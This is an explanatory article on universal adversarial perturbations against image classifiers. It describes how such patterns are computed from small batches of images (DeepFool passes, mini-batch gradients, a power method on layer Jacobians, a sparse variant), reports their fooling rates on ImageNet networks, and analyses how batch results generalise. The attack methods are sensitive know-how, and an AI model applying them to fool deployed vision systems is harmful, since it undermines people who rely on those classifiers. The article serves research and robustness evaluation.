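# Training universal adversarial perturbations on batches of images, and how well they work on unseen images

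## What does a batch of images stand in for?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern that changes an image classifier's answer when added to almost any image. Researchers want the pattern to work on every natural image, or at least on every image in some large collection, but they compute it from a batch of a few dozen to a few thousand images, usually drawn at random. How well the pattern works on other images depends on how well the batch represents them.

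### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives a picture of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255, one for each pixel in each of three colours. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic steps (layers). Training on labelled examples adjusts the constants (weights) in these steps. The last layer gives a probability for each label, and the classifier returns the most probable one. Most experiments on universal perturbations use ImageNet-1k, a 2012 collection with 1,000 classes and over a million training images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that it also has 50,000 validation images, which researchers normally keep for testing.

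An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixel values, chosen to alter the model's answer. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classes such attacks as evasion, meaning that they alter the input to a trained model without affecting its training. Ordinarily, the attacker needs each exact image to compute a new perturbation for it. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) points out that universal perturbations remove this requirement. Once the universal pattern v exists, the attacker only has to add it to a new image, but the change is larger than in an attack tailored to one image. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) observed that on ImageNet a tailored change of 2 per pixel value is often enough to do serious damage, whereas earlier universal perturbations had used 10.

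Every experiment sets a budget, an upper limit on the size of v, because a large enough perturbation would fool any classifier by covering up the picture. Two measures of size, called norms, matter here. The max norm, ‖v‖∞, is the largest change to any single value. The 2-norm, ‖v‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it allows a big change in one spot if the rest stays small. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the idea, used a budget of 10 in the max norm or 2,000 in the 2-norm. ImageNet pictures average about 250 and 50,000 in those norms, so either budget is roughly 4 percent of the average image's norm. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) reports that the max-norm limit of 10 has since become a popular choice. Many papers write it as 10/255 because they rescale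 pixel values to run from 0 to 1.

### From a probability to an average

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the goal as a probability. Let k(x) be the label that the classifier gives to image x, and let μ be the distribution of natural images, the unknown rule that makes some pictures more common than others. They look for a v such that

$$P_{x\sim\mu}\big(k(x+v)\neq k(x)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|v\|_p\le\varepsilon ,$$

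where ε is the budget and δ is the share of pictures that the attacker is willing to leave unfooled. Nobody can evaluate this probability exactly, because nobody has all natural images. The usual estimate, which *BackWeak* (2025) states alongside the definition, is the fooling rate: the share of images in a finite dataset whose predicted label changes. On 50,000 randomly drawn images the estimate is tight. If a fixed pattern truly fools 80 percent of pictures, chance will usually move the measured figure by no more than about a third of a percentage point. On 64 images it could easily move it by ten points.

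The fooling rate counts every image whose predicted label changes, even if the perturbation corrects a wrong label. For this reason, Shafahi and colleagues report accuracy under attack instead, so their figures can't be compared directly with most others.

A fooling rate is easy to measure but hard to improve directly. The standard way to improve a pattern with 150,000 adjustable numbers is to follow the gradient, which lists how fast the score would rise if each number went up slightly. For a score made of yes-or-no outcomes, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Grosse explains in the course notes *Lecture 1, Part 3* that a small enough change leaves a prediction as it was unless the example sits exactly on the boundary between two labels. Grosse is discussing changes to a classifier's weights, but the same reasoning applies to pixels. If a slight adjustment to v lowers the probability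 a network gives "dog" for some picture from 0.60 to 0.58, that is progress, but the fooling rate stays the same because "dog" is still the top label.

Researchers therefore optimise a surrogate objective, a smooth quantity that rises as the original label loses ground. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability of the original label. In the example it goes from 0.51 to 0.54, and the gradient registers the difference. Write ℓ(x + v) for the loss on a perturbed image. Over a dataset of N images the task becomes to maximise

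$$F_N(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(x_i+v)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|v\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

This is the full-dataset objective. The population objective is the same average taken over the whole distribution μ, and we could know it only with an unlimited supply of images.

Shafahi and colleagues introduced the average-loss form in 2018, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*. They use the network's own answer on the clean picture as the "original label", so an attacker needs no correctly labelled data. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, use a different surrogate. They maximise the shift that v causes in a hidden layer, one of the layers between the input and the final probabilities. *Towards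 Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) avoids gradients by using evolutionary search, which tries many candidate patterns and breeds new ones from the best. According to the paper, few people have explored this route for universal attacks.

The remaining difficulty is the number of images, N. The gradient of the full-dataset objective is an average of N gradients, one per image, and each takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. With a million images, one exact step takes as much computation as 4,000 steps that use 250 images each.

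Memory can be worse still. The method of Khrulkov and Oseledets rests on the Jacobian, the matrix that gives, to first order, how a layer's outputs change when the input pixels change slightly. For 64 images and one early layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer network from 2014, they put the storage at roughly 30 terabytes. At that rate a million images would need about 470,000 terabytes. They avoid storing the matrix by computing only its products with vectors, but each product still involves every image in the sum. So they draw a random subset X_b of m images and optimise over that. In the notation of averages, the batch objective is

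$$F_b(v)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\in X_b}\ell(x+v).$$

That the solution for the batch will nearly solve the problem for the dataset is something they "hypothesize" and then test by experiment.

### Fixed batches and mini-batches

The word "batch" covers two practices, and "batch size" means a different number in each.

Khrulkov and Oseledets use a fixed batch, meaning they draw their images once and use the same ones throughout. Their batch size of 64 is therefore also m, the total number of distinct images that influence the perturbation, called the training images.

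The baseline method in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a different mini-batch for each update. This method, SPGD (stochastic projected gradient descent), has m = 10,000 training images, ten from each ImageNet class, and each mini-batch contains 250 of them, which is the batch size B. Mini-batches have been the common approach since 2018. Zhang and colleagues also use them, with B = 125 and a training set of either 10,000 or 500 images.

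With m = 10,000 and B = 250, one pass through the training images takes 40 updates, so the 20 passes that Liu and colleagues make take 800. Someone could instead draw 250 images once and make 800 updates, using all 250 in each update.

| | Mini-batches of 250 from 10,000 images | Fixed batch of 250 images |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct training images (m) | 10,000 | 250 |
| Images used in each update | 250 | 250 |
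| Updates | 800 | 800 |
| Single-image gradients in total | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Updates in which a given image takes part | 20 | 800 |
| Average number of images per ImageNet class | 10 | 0.25 |

The two runs take the same amount of computation but optimise different objectives. With mini-batches, each gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all 10,000 images, and the errors partly cancel because they vary between updates. The fixed batch gives an exact gradient every time, but only for the average loss over its 250 images. At least 750 classes are missing from that batch, and any peculiarities of its images push the perturbation in the same direction at all 800 updates. The finding that 64 images can be enough for a fairly strong perturbation concerns m, the number of distinct training images. It is no reason to choose or avoid a batch size B of 64 when 10,000 images are available.

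If the number of passes stays at 20 and B at 250, cutting m, the number of training images, from 10,000 to 500 also cuts the updates from 800 to 40, so a weaker result could come from either change. Shafahi and colleagues compensated for this in their tests of training-set size by making 100 passes over 500 images but only 10 over their larger sets.

### Three gaps between the batch and the goal

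A perturbation can do well on the batch objective but fall short of the original aim of fooling the classifier on a random natural image.

An increase in the surrogate loss may not fully carry over to the fooling rate. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so in principle one image with an enormous loss could make the average high by itself while the others keep their labels. Shafahi and colleagues cap the loss of each image, at 9 in their ImageNet experiments. At that value the reference label has a probability of about 1 in 8,000, and the attack gains nothing by lowering that probability further.

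Hidden-layer surrogates track the fooling rate less closely. On VGG-19, Khrulkov and Oseledets reached a surrogate value of 785 at an early layer and 3,064 at a later one, but the early layer's perturbation fooled 60 percent of images and the later layer's fooled 52 percent. The surrogate value is therefore a poor guide to which layer to attack. Raising it at a given layer could still help, since this comparison is between layers with different scales.

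The batch gap is the difference between the average objective on the batch and on the full dataset for the same perturbation v. If v were fixed before the images were drawn, the two averages would differ only by chance. But training fits v to these particular images, so the batch average tends to overstate how well v works on the full dataset.

The generalisation gap is the difference between a perturbation's fooling rate on the training images and its rate on unseen ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that this gap was small with 10,000 training images. Under the max-norm budget, it was largest for the network GoogLeNet, where the rate fell from 80.8 percent on the training images to 78.9 percent on the validation set. With only 500 training images, the rate on unseen images was far lower. However, the ImageNet validation images were collected in nearly the same way as the training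 images, so similar rates on the two sets are weaker evidence about images from elsewhere.

### The 2017 algorithm: one image at a time

The first method for computing universal perturbations used neither an average loss nor a mini-batch. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who published it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2017, worked through a set X of m images one by one:

1. Start with v = 0.
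2. Take the next image and add v to it. If its label has already changed, go on to the following image.
3. If not, find the smallest extra push, in the 2-norm, that takes the perturbed image across the classifier's decision boundary. They use DeepFool for this, an earlier single-image attack that treats the network as approximately linear around the current point.
4. Add the push to v, then project v back to the budget, which means replacing it with the nearest pattern that the budget allows. Under a max-norm limit of 10, this cuts every value beyond ±10 back to ±10.
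5. After a full pass, measure the fooling rate on X. Stop if it has reached the target 1 − δ, and otherwise go through the images again.

Each update is calculated for a single image. It may return an earlier image to its original label, and the projection may trim it so much that even the image it was meant for keeps its label. The procedure therefore makes repeated passes over the images, and Shafahi and colleagues object that nothing guarantees it will converge. It also stops at the first pattern that meets the target, which need not be the best one, as Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) note in their survey, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. Many different patterns can meet the target. Five runs on GoogLeNet with the images in different orders gave five nearly perpendicular patterns, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1.

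The older algorithm is slow because a pass over m images can require m separate DeepFool searches. Shafahi and colleagues ran it and their own mini-batch method on the same 5,000 ImageNet images, with ten passes each. On Inception-V1, the older algorithm took 9,856 seconds and the mini-batch method took 482; on VGG-16, they took 6,076 and 953 seconds. The mini-batch perturbations were also stronger, reducing Inception-V1's accuracy on the validation images from 69.7 to 19.8 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the older method. More passes might have narrowed that difference but would have taken longer. Averaging the loss makes the mini-batch method faster because a graphics processor can handle a whole mini-batch at once, and one gradient step on the mean loss replaces a separate search for each image.

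## How does one random batch yield a perturbation for a whole dataset?

Khrulkov and Oseledets (CVPR 2018) replace part of the classifier with a matrix, which turns the search for a universal perturbation into a known problem in numerical linear algebra. Using a batch instead of the whole dataset leaves out most of the matrix's rows.

### From a hidden layer to a matrix

Choose one hidden layer and let f(x) be the list of numbers it outputs for image x. The Jacobian J(x) has one row for each of these outputs and one column for each of the image's 150,528 values. For a small perturbation v,

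$$f(x+v)-f(x)\approx J(x)\,v .$$

VGG and ResNet networks consist mostly of linear operations, separated by ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero, and pooling steps, which keep the largest of several neighbouring numbers. The approximation is exact as long as v doesn't change which numbers the ReLU units set to zero or which ones the pooling steps keep, but a budget of 10 will surely change some of them. Khrulkov and Oseledets argue that adversarial perturbations are small enough for the approximation to work reasonably well, but they don't report a measurement of the error.

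They want v to change the layer's outputs as much as possible, and they measure the change with the q-norm, ‖y‖_q = (Σ|y_r|^q)^(1/q). Raising this to the power q and adding up over the dataset X gives the dataset-wide problem:

$$\max_v\ \sum_{x\in X}\|J(x)v\|_q^q\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|v\|_p=\varepsilon .$$

The exponent p sets which norm limits the perturbation's size. Khrulkov and Oseledets use p = ∞, the max norm, in all their experiments. The exponent q controls how much the largest changes dominate the sum. An output that changes twice as much as another contributes 1,024 times as much to the sum at q = 10, 32 times as much at q = 5, and twice as much at q = 1. A high q therefore favours patterns that cause a very large change in a few outputs, possibly on only a few of the images. They mostly used q = 10 as a smooth approximation to q = ∞, where only the largest change would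 count.

This problem does not use labels. The method relies on a large disturbance in one layer growing as it passes through later layers until it changes the predicted label, which the paper considers a reasonable hypothesis.

Under this approximation, doubling v doubles J(x)v, so it is enough to solve the problem once for a pattern of norm 1 and scale the solution to any budget. The approximation also gives v and −v the same score, although the real network may be easier to fool with one than the other.

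Khrulkov and Oseledets stack the Jacobians for all the images into one tall matrix A. The product Av then lists the layer's changes for every image, and the sum of the q-th powers of its entries is exactly the sum in the dataset-wide problem. So the task is to find the v of norm 1 that maximizes ‖Av‖_q. This v is called the (p, q)-singular vector of A, and the maximum is the (p, q)-singular value. When p = q = 2, these are the ordinary leading singular vector and singular value from linear algebra.

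The first pooling layer of VGG-19, for example, has 802,816 outputs per image. For 50,000 images, A would have about 40 billion rows. A random batch of 64 keeps the rows that belong to those images, about 51 million, and drops the others:

$$\max_v\ \sum_{x\in X_b}\|J(x)v\|_q^q\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|v\|_p=\varepsilon .$$

The number of columns stays at 150,528 because v has the same length however many images there are. Each image in the batch contributes hundreds of thousands of rows, whereas in a method based on the average loss it would contribute a single gradient.

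### The power method, step by step

The algorithm for finding the singular vector comes from David Boyd's 1974 generalisation of the power method. It applies the function ψ_r(y) = sign(y)·|y|^(r−1) to each entry of a vector, and uses the exponent p′ that satisfies 1/p + 1/p′ = 1.

1. Start with some pattern v of norm 1.
2. Compute Av, the approximate change in every layer output on every image in the batch.
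3. Apply ψ_q to each entry. This keeps the sign and raises the size to the power q − 1, so outputs that already change a lot get much more weight.
4. Multiply the result by the transpose of A, which turns the weighted outputs into one number per input value. Call this list g.
5. Replace v with ψ_p′(g), rescaled to norm 1.
6. Repeat from step 2 until ‖Av‖_q stops growing.

Steps 2 to 4 compute a gradient: the gradient of ‖Av‖_q^q is q times g. For the max norm, 1/p is zero, so p′ = 1 and ψ_1(g) = sign(g)·|g|⁰, which is just the sign of g. The whole update becomes

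$$v\ \leftarrow\ \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{x\in X_b}J(x)^{\top}\psi_q\big(J(x)v\big)\Big).$$

Unless some entry of g is exactly zero, every entry of v is +1 or −1. Multiplying v by the budget of 10 gives a pattern that raises or lowers every colour value of every pixel by exactly 10. SPGD also takes the sign of a gradient, but it moves a small step in that direction and so needs a step size. The power method instead goes directly to the pattern within the budget that has the largest inner product with the current gradient.

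Such a large jump can't lower the objective here, although it could overshoot in an ordinary problem. The function ‖Av‖_q^q is convex, so it lies on or above each of its tangent planes. The new sign pattern is the point within the budget where the tangent plane at the old pattern is highest, so the function is at least as high there as at the old pattern. *Generalized power method for sparse principal component analysis* (Journée, Nesterov and colleagues, 2008) studies this kind of scheme for convex functions in general, with the classical power method as a special case.

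As a toy example of the iteration, suppose images have three values, the layer has one output, and the batch holds two images with Jacobians (3, −1, 2) and (1, 2, −1). Let q = 5. Starting from v = (1, 1, 1), the output changes by 4 on the first image and by 2 on the second. Step 3 turns these into 256 and 16, and step 4 gives g = 256·(3, −1, 2) + 16·(1, 2, −1) = (784, −224, 496). The next pattern is therefore (1, −1, 1).

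| Current v | Change on image 1 | Change on image 2 | Objective | Next v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 1,056 | (1, −1, 1) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 6 | −2 | 7,808 | (1, −1, 1) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0 | 4 | 1,024 | (1, 1, −1) |

Starting from (1, 1, 1), the method reaches the best possible pattern in one update and stays there. The first image contributes 7,776 of the 7,808 points, so the second has almost no effect on the result. If the method starts at (1, 1, −1) instead, it stays at that pattern, even though the objective there is less than a seventh of the best value. A batch containing only the second image would also produce (1, 1, −1), which doesn't change the first image's output.

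The iteration can get stuck at full size too. Gautier, Hein and Tudisco (2020), in *Computing the norm of nonnegative matrices and the log-Sobolev constant*, note that finding the largest value of ‖Av‖_q is NP-hard when the budget's exponent p is greater than q, as it is for p = ∞ and any finite q. This means that no known algorithm solves every such case in a reasonable time. They can guarantee that the power method finds the true maximum for some matrices without negative entries, but this doesn't cover a network's Jacobian, which has entries of both signs. Journée and colleagues guarantee only a stationary point, where the update no longer changes anything, and say that it need not even be a local maximum. In practice, then, the perturbation computed from a batch is the pattern at which the iteration stopped, which may not be the true maximum for that batch.

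The fast gradient sign method, an attack on single images that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, is a special case. If the batch is one image and the "layer" is the loss itself, J(x) is a single row, the loss gradient, and the singular vector is the sign of that gradient.

### Multiplying by a matrix without storing it

The power method needs only the products in steps 2 and 4, and the software that trains neural networks can compute both.

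The product of the transposed Jacobian with a vector u, J(x)ᵀu, is the gradient of the inner product of u and f(x) with respect to the image. Ordinary backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can compute it. The product J(x)v is the gradient with respect to u of the inner product of J(x)ᵀu and v, which is linear in u. Khrulkov and Oseledets adapted this method from a technique that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994. For a batch, step 2 places the products for the individual images end to end, and step 4 adds its products together.

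At VGG-19's second pooling layer, one iteration took about 0.06 seconds per image on an Nvidia Tesla K80 graphics processor. The computation needed at most about 60 iterations. With 32 images and 30 iterations, it takes roughly a minute, excluding the one-time setup of the products, and gives a perturbation that fools the network on about 60 percent of the dataset.

### The experiments with 64 images

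For their main experiment, Khrulkov and Oseledets drew one batch of 64 images and used it to attack different layers of VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50. They set p = ∞ and q = 10, scaled every perturbation to a magnitude of 10, and measured the fooling rate on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They describe the batch as less than 0.15 percent of the dataset, which suggests that it came from the validation images. If so, the overlap could change a fooling rate by at most 0.13 percentage points.

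The best rates were 52 percent on VGG-16, 60 percent on VGG-19 and 44 percent on ResNet50. The four layers listed for the two VGG networks compare as follows.

| Layer | VGG-16 singular value | VGG-16 fooling rate | VGG-19 singular value | VGG-19 fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, first convolution | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, second convolution | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
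| Block 3, third convolution | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

On ResNet50, the first convolution gave the best result. Layers near the input generally worked better than later ones, possibly because fewer switches lie between the pixels and an early layer, so its Jacobian stays accurate for larger perturbations.

The choice of layer matters: on VGG-19, the fooling rate ranged from 33 to 60 percent across layers with the same 64 images. Khrulkov and Oseledets picked the layer with the highest fooling rate on the 50,000 validation images. This hardly inflates the reported rate because the validation set is so large, but an attacker with only 64 images would need another way to choose the layer. The 64 images are only those used to compute the pattern, and don't include the ones used to choose the settings.

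They then varied the batch size, using the second pooling layer of VGG-19. Sixteen images were enough for a fooling rate of 56 percent, and larger batches made no significant difference. In a separate test of q, the fooling rate peaked near q = 5. With that setting, it levelled off at roughly 63 percent as they added images. They also mention that drawing a new batch between iterations of the power method had almost no effect on the fooling rate.

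For comparison, they ran the image-by-image algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on the same network. With 128 images, it took about ten minutes and fooled roughly 20 percent of the dataset. Its fooling rate rose gradually as the number of images grew, while the power method was near its final rate almost from the start.

Khrulkov and Oseledets say that the older algorithm needs about 3,000 images to reach a 60 percent fooling rate. They took that number from a graph by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for GoogLeNet, but their own 60 percent is for VGG-19, so the number is less reliable than it looks. On VGG-19, the older algorithm reached 77.8 percent with 10,000 images and the same budget. So the power method does far better when images are scarce, and the older algorithm overtakes it somewhere between 128 and 10,000 images.

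### Does a flat fooling rate show that the batch solution is close to the full one?

Because the fooling rate barely depends on the batch size, Khrulkov and Oseledets infer that the batch's singular vector "reasonably well approximates" the solution of the dataset-wide problem. This inference would turn an observation about one layer of one network into a reason to trust small batches more generally.

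The 60 percent fooling rate was measured directly on 50,000 images, so it would stand even if the problem over the full dataset had a completely different solution.

This inference is doubtful because it uses the fooling rate to judge the objective, and the paper's own results show that the two are only loosely connected. On VGG-16, the singular value doubles from the second to the third convolution in block 3, while the fooling rate stays at 50 percent. On ResNet50, a late layer with a singular value of 139 gave a fooling rate of 34 percent, while the first convolution, with a singular value of 60, gave 44 percent. The connection could be tighter within a single layer, but the paper has no measurements that would settle this. A pattern from 16 images might reach 60 percent of the best possible value of the full objective, and one from 128 images 95 percent, even if both fool about the same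 share of images.

*Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) derives upper bounds on the effectiveness of universal perturbations from the norms of such Jacobians. These bounds imply that a network with small Jacobians is hard to fool, but they do not show that a pattern with a higher objective value fools more images.

Perturbations with similar fooling rates may still have different patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained nearly perpendicular perturbations for GoogLeNet by reordering the images. They used a different algorithm, but the power method can also stop at different patterns, as the toy case shows. Two batches could therefore lead to unrelated patterns that work equally well.

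The plateau could also be due to the surrogate objective, which maximises the change in one early layer. If that can't take the fooling rate much beyond 63 percent, the curve will be flat whether or not the batch solution is still moving towards the full one. Much higher fooling rates are possible on VGG-19 at a budget of 10. Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, list methods that fool the network on up to 97.7 percent of the validation images. Their own method reaches 92.3 percent using singular vectors of the layers' weights and no images.

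The test that drew a new batch between iterations is better evidence. With 64 images per iteration and 60 iterations, up to 3,840 different images would influence the pattern, so the peculiarities of a single batch would have much less effect. The result hardly changed, which suggests that using a fixed batch had not badly skewed it. But the paper gives no numbers for this test, and the result it describes is again the fooling rate.

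Measuring the batch gap directly would have been practical. At 0.06 seconds per image, evaluating the full objective once for a finished pattern takes at most 50 minutes for 50,000 images. Dividing the result by the number of images and comparing it with the batch average would give the gap for that pattern. Even running 30 iterations of the power method on all 50,000 images would have taken about 25 hours on their single graphics processor.

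One could also compute patterns from two batches with no images in common and count the pixel values on which their signs agree. The signs would agree on about half the values if the patterns were unrelated, and on nearly all or almost none if they were the same solution, since v and −v are equivalent. Khrulkov and Oseledets report neither check.

*Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a simpler objective with p = q = 2, a sample gives nearly the same direction as the whole distribution, provided that one direction clearly dominates. The proof does not extend to the max-norm problem. The batch-size experiment shows only that, at this layer of VGG-19 and for this objective, using more than a few dozen images increases fooling very little.

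### The sparse version

Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, keep the objective and the random batch but change what the perturbation may look like. The original pattern alters every pixel slightly. Theirs leaves 95 percent of the pixels alone and may change the others drastically. They write this as a second constraint, a limit k on the number of non-zero entries:

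$$\max_v\ \sum_{x\in X_b}\|J(x)v\|_q^q\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|v\|_p=1,\quad \|v\|_0\le k .$$

Five percent of a 224 by 224 image is 2,509 pixels. The only extra step comes after computing g, when the algorithm keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. With p = ∞, the remaining entries become +1 or −1 as before. For a given g, this is the best choice under the constraint, because with the max norm each remaining entry adds its absolute value to the score.

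Cutting the share of non-zero entries straight to 5 percent can leave the iteration at a poor solution, so the method starts with more and reduces the number gradually. It can also select square patches of 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 pixels instead of single pixels.

They computed the perturbation from 256 images drawn at random from the ImageNet validation set, chose the layer, the exponent q and the patch size using another 5,000, and ran the final test on the remaining 44,744. Unlike the 2017 experiment, this used different images for choosing the settings and for testing. They also tuned the layer and q of the original, dense method for each network, and ran the mini-batch method of Shafahi and colleagues.

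| Network | Sparse, change of up to the full pixel range | Dense singular vector, budget 10 | Mini-batch method, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 89.1% | 34.3% | 15.5% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 37.1% | 34.4% | 16.4% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 15.2% | 13.5% | 8.2% |
| InceptionV3 | 85.0% | 27.9% | 13.1% |
| ResNet101 | 94.6% | 50.1% | 17.2% |
| ResNet152 | 94.8% | 35.9% | 15.1% |
| WideResNet101 | 94.4% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
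| DeiT (base) | 43.4% | 31.1% | 19.2% |
| ViT (base) | 52.5% | 26.0% | 17.1% |

The last two networks are vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into square patches and processes them together. The dense method had fooled 60 percent of images on VGG-19 but fooled 13 to 50 percent on these nine networks, so the 2017 rates were at the high end.

Much of the sparse attack's advantage in the table comes from its larger budget. It can change a pixel by up to 255, the full range, whereas the dense pattern is limited to 10. Changing 5 percent of the values by 255 gives a root-mean-square change of 57, compared with 10 for the dense pattern. The true figure is lower because the attack clips pixels that would leave the valid range, but the sparse pattern still distorts the image considerably more.

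Kuvshinova and colleagues also looked for the smallest share of pixels that would match the dense attack's fooling rate, and found values between 0.27 and 0.56 percent on four networks. If those pixels also change by the full range, the root-mean-square change before clipping is between 13 and 19. By that measure, the sparse pattern is no smaller than the dense one. Its advantage is that it changes very few pixels, and they argue that a person can still easily recognise the picture.

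Batch size also mattered little here beyond a few hundred images. For the most vulnerable networks, the fooling rate levelled off at 256 training images or fewer in every case. The mini-batch method did badly with 256 images, which Kuvshinova and colleagues attribute to its needing more training images than there are classes.

They also tried a hidden-layer attack that skips the Jacobian approximation and uses stochastic gradient steps to maximise the actual change in the layer's output. It did worse than the dense singular vector on every network except ViT. This suggests that the approximation does little harm to the power method, but the comparison was uneven because they tuned the layer for the dense singular-vector attack and ran the stochastic gradient attack on the layers that suited the sparse singular-vector attack.

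Kuvshinova and colleagues' results on q disagree with the earlier ones. The best value for the sparse attack was q = 1 on all nine networks. For the dense attack it varied from 1 to 5, with no sign that higher values are better on average. At q = 1 each output counts in proportion to how far it moves, so extreme responses on a few images influence the pattern much less than at q = 10. That would seem to make the result depend less on which images are in the batch, though Kuvshinova and colleagues did not test this. The only reason they give for preferring q = 1 is that it spreads the altered pixels more evenly over the image.

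## How far can the batch objective stray from the full-dataset objective?

If the attacker chose the perturbation before seeing the batch, a standard inequality bounds the gap between the batch and full-dataset objectives. The gap is much harder to bound if the attacker fitted the perturbation to the batch.

### A perturbation chosen in advance

Suppose a pattern v is already finished and a tester draws m random images to measure how well it works. Each image either changes its label or doesn't, so the measured fooling rate p̂ is an average of m yes-or-no outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result in probability theory, limits how far such an average can lie from the true rate p:

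$$P\big(|\hat p-p|\ge t\big)\ \le\ 2e^{-2mt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin of error at 95 percent confidence, which is about 1.36/√m. The margin is 17 percentage points for 64 images and 0.6 percentage points for 50,000. Halving it takes four times as many images. The number of pixels and the size of the full dataset do not affect the margin.

Hoeffding's margin is conservative because it holds for every true rate and every sample size. The inequality also covers an average loss if the loss has an upper limit C, but the margin is then C times as wide. Shafahi and colleagues cap each image's loss at 9, so the margin on the average loss over 64 images is about 1.5.

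*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses the same step from sample to population. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to the share of m examples that pass a robustness check, which gives a guarantee for the distribution the examples came from. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) also has a sampling guarantee for a given perturbation, but it samples transformations of the perturbation and keeps the set of images fixed, so the guarantee doesn't extend to new images.

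### Why a fitted perturbation looks too good

Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies once the attacker has used the same 64 images to choose v. If 1,000 patterns each fool exactly half of all pictures, with independent results, most will score between 44 and 56 percent on 64 images, but the best will typically score about 70. An attacker who picks that one and reports its score on the same images overstates its true fooling rate by about 20 points, more than the 17-point margin, and an optimiser searches through far more than 1,000 patterns.

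The same effect occurs in stochastic programming, the study of optimisation under uncertainty, when researchers replace an average over all possible scenarios with an average over a sample. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999) proved two facts about this effect in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*. They minimised costs, so the inequalities below are the reverse of theirs.

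Let v* be the best pattern for the full-dataset objective F_N. It doesn't depend on which images happen to be in the batch, so its average score over all random batches equals its full-dataset score. On every batch, the pattern that is best for that batch scores at least as well as v*. Therefore

$$F_N(v^*)=E\big[F_b(v^*)\big]\ \le\ E\Big[\max_v F_b(v)\Big].$$

On average, then, the best score on a batch is at least as high as the best score on the full dataset. This holds whatever the shape of the loss. The images don't have to be independent, as long as the expected batch average for each fixed pattern equals its average over the full dataset. A batch with the same number of images from every class meets that condition if the dataset is also balanced across classes.

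Their other result is that this optimism can only shrink as the batch grows. Take a batch of m + 1 images and leave out each image in turn. This gives m + 1 smaller batches, and for any pattern the score on the large batch is the average of its scores on the small ones:

$$F_{m+1}(v)=\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{i=1}^{m+1}F^{(-i)}_{m}(v).$$

The maximum for the large batch uses one pattern for all the terms, whereas each small batch can use a different one, so the maximum on the left is at most the average of the maxima on the right. Each small batch is itself a random batch of m images, so averaging over all draws completes the proof.

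When m = 1, the "universal" perturbation is an ordinary adversarial perturbation for a single image, and its success on that image gives very little information about its success on others. Mak and colleagues attribute the effect to "inside information", meaning that the optimiser has access in advance to the few cases on which the perturbation will be tested.

For image classifiers, *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) proves a version that counts errors directly. If a dataset is split into equal batches, the most damaging patterns for each batch, each applied to its own batch, together cause at least as many errors as any single pattern causes on the whole dataset. The proof takes the worst pattern for the whole dataset and counts its errors batch by batch. In each batch, it causes no more errors than that batch's own worst pattern. The paper uses this to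 justify testing defences on small batches, since the resulting accuracy is never higher than the accuracy under the worst single pattern for the whole dataset.

### Three gradients

Less optimism doesn't necessarily mean a better perturbation. Suppose a dataset has three images of two pixel values each, with loss gradients (3, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Each entry of a perturbation v is +1 or −1, and its score on an image is the square of its dot product with that image's gradient. Since v and −v score the same, we only need to compare (1, 1) and (1, −1).

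| Pattern | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Full-dataset score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 16 | 1 | 1 | 6.00 |
| (1, −1) | 4 | 9 | 9 | 7.33 |

The pattern (1, −1) is better for the full dataset. An attacker who sees only image 1 picks (1, 1), and one who sees only image 2 or only image 3 picks (1, −1). The results below are averages over all batches of each size.

| Images in the batch | Average best score on the batch | Average full-dataset score of the chosen pattern | Batch gap | Shortfall from the best pattern |
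|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.33 | 6.89 | 4.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 8.67 | 6.44 | 2.22 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 7.33 | 7.33 | 0 | 0 |

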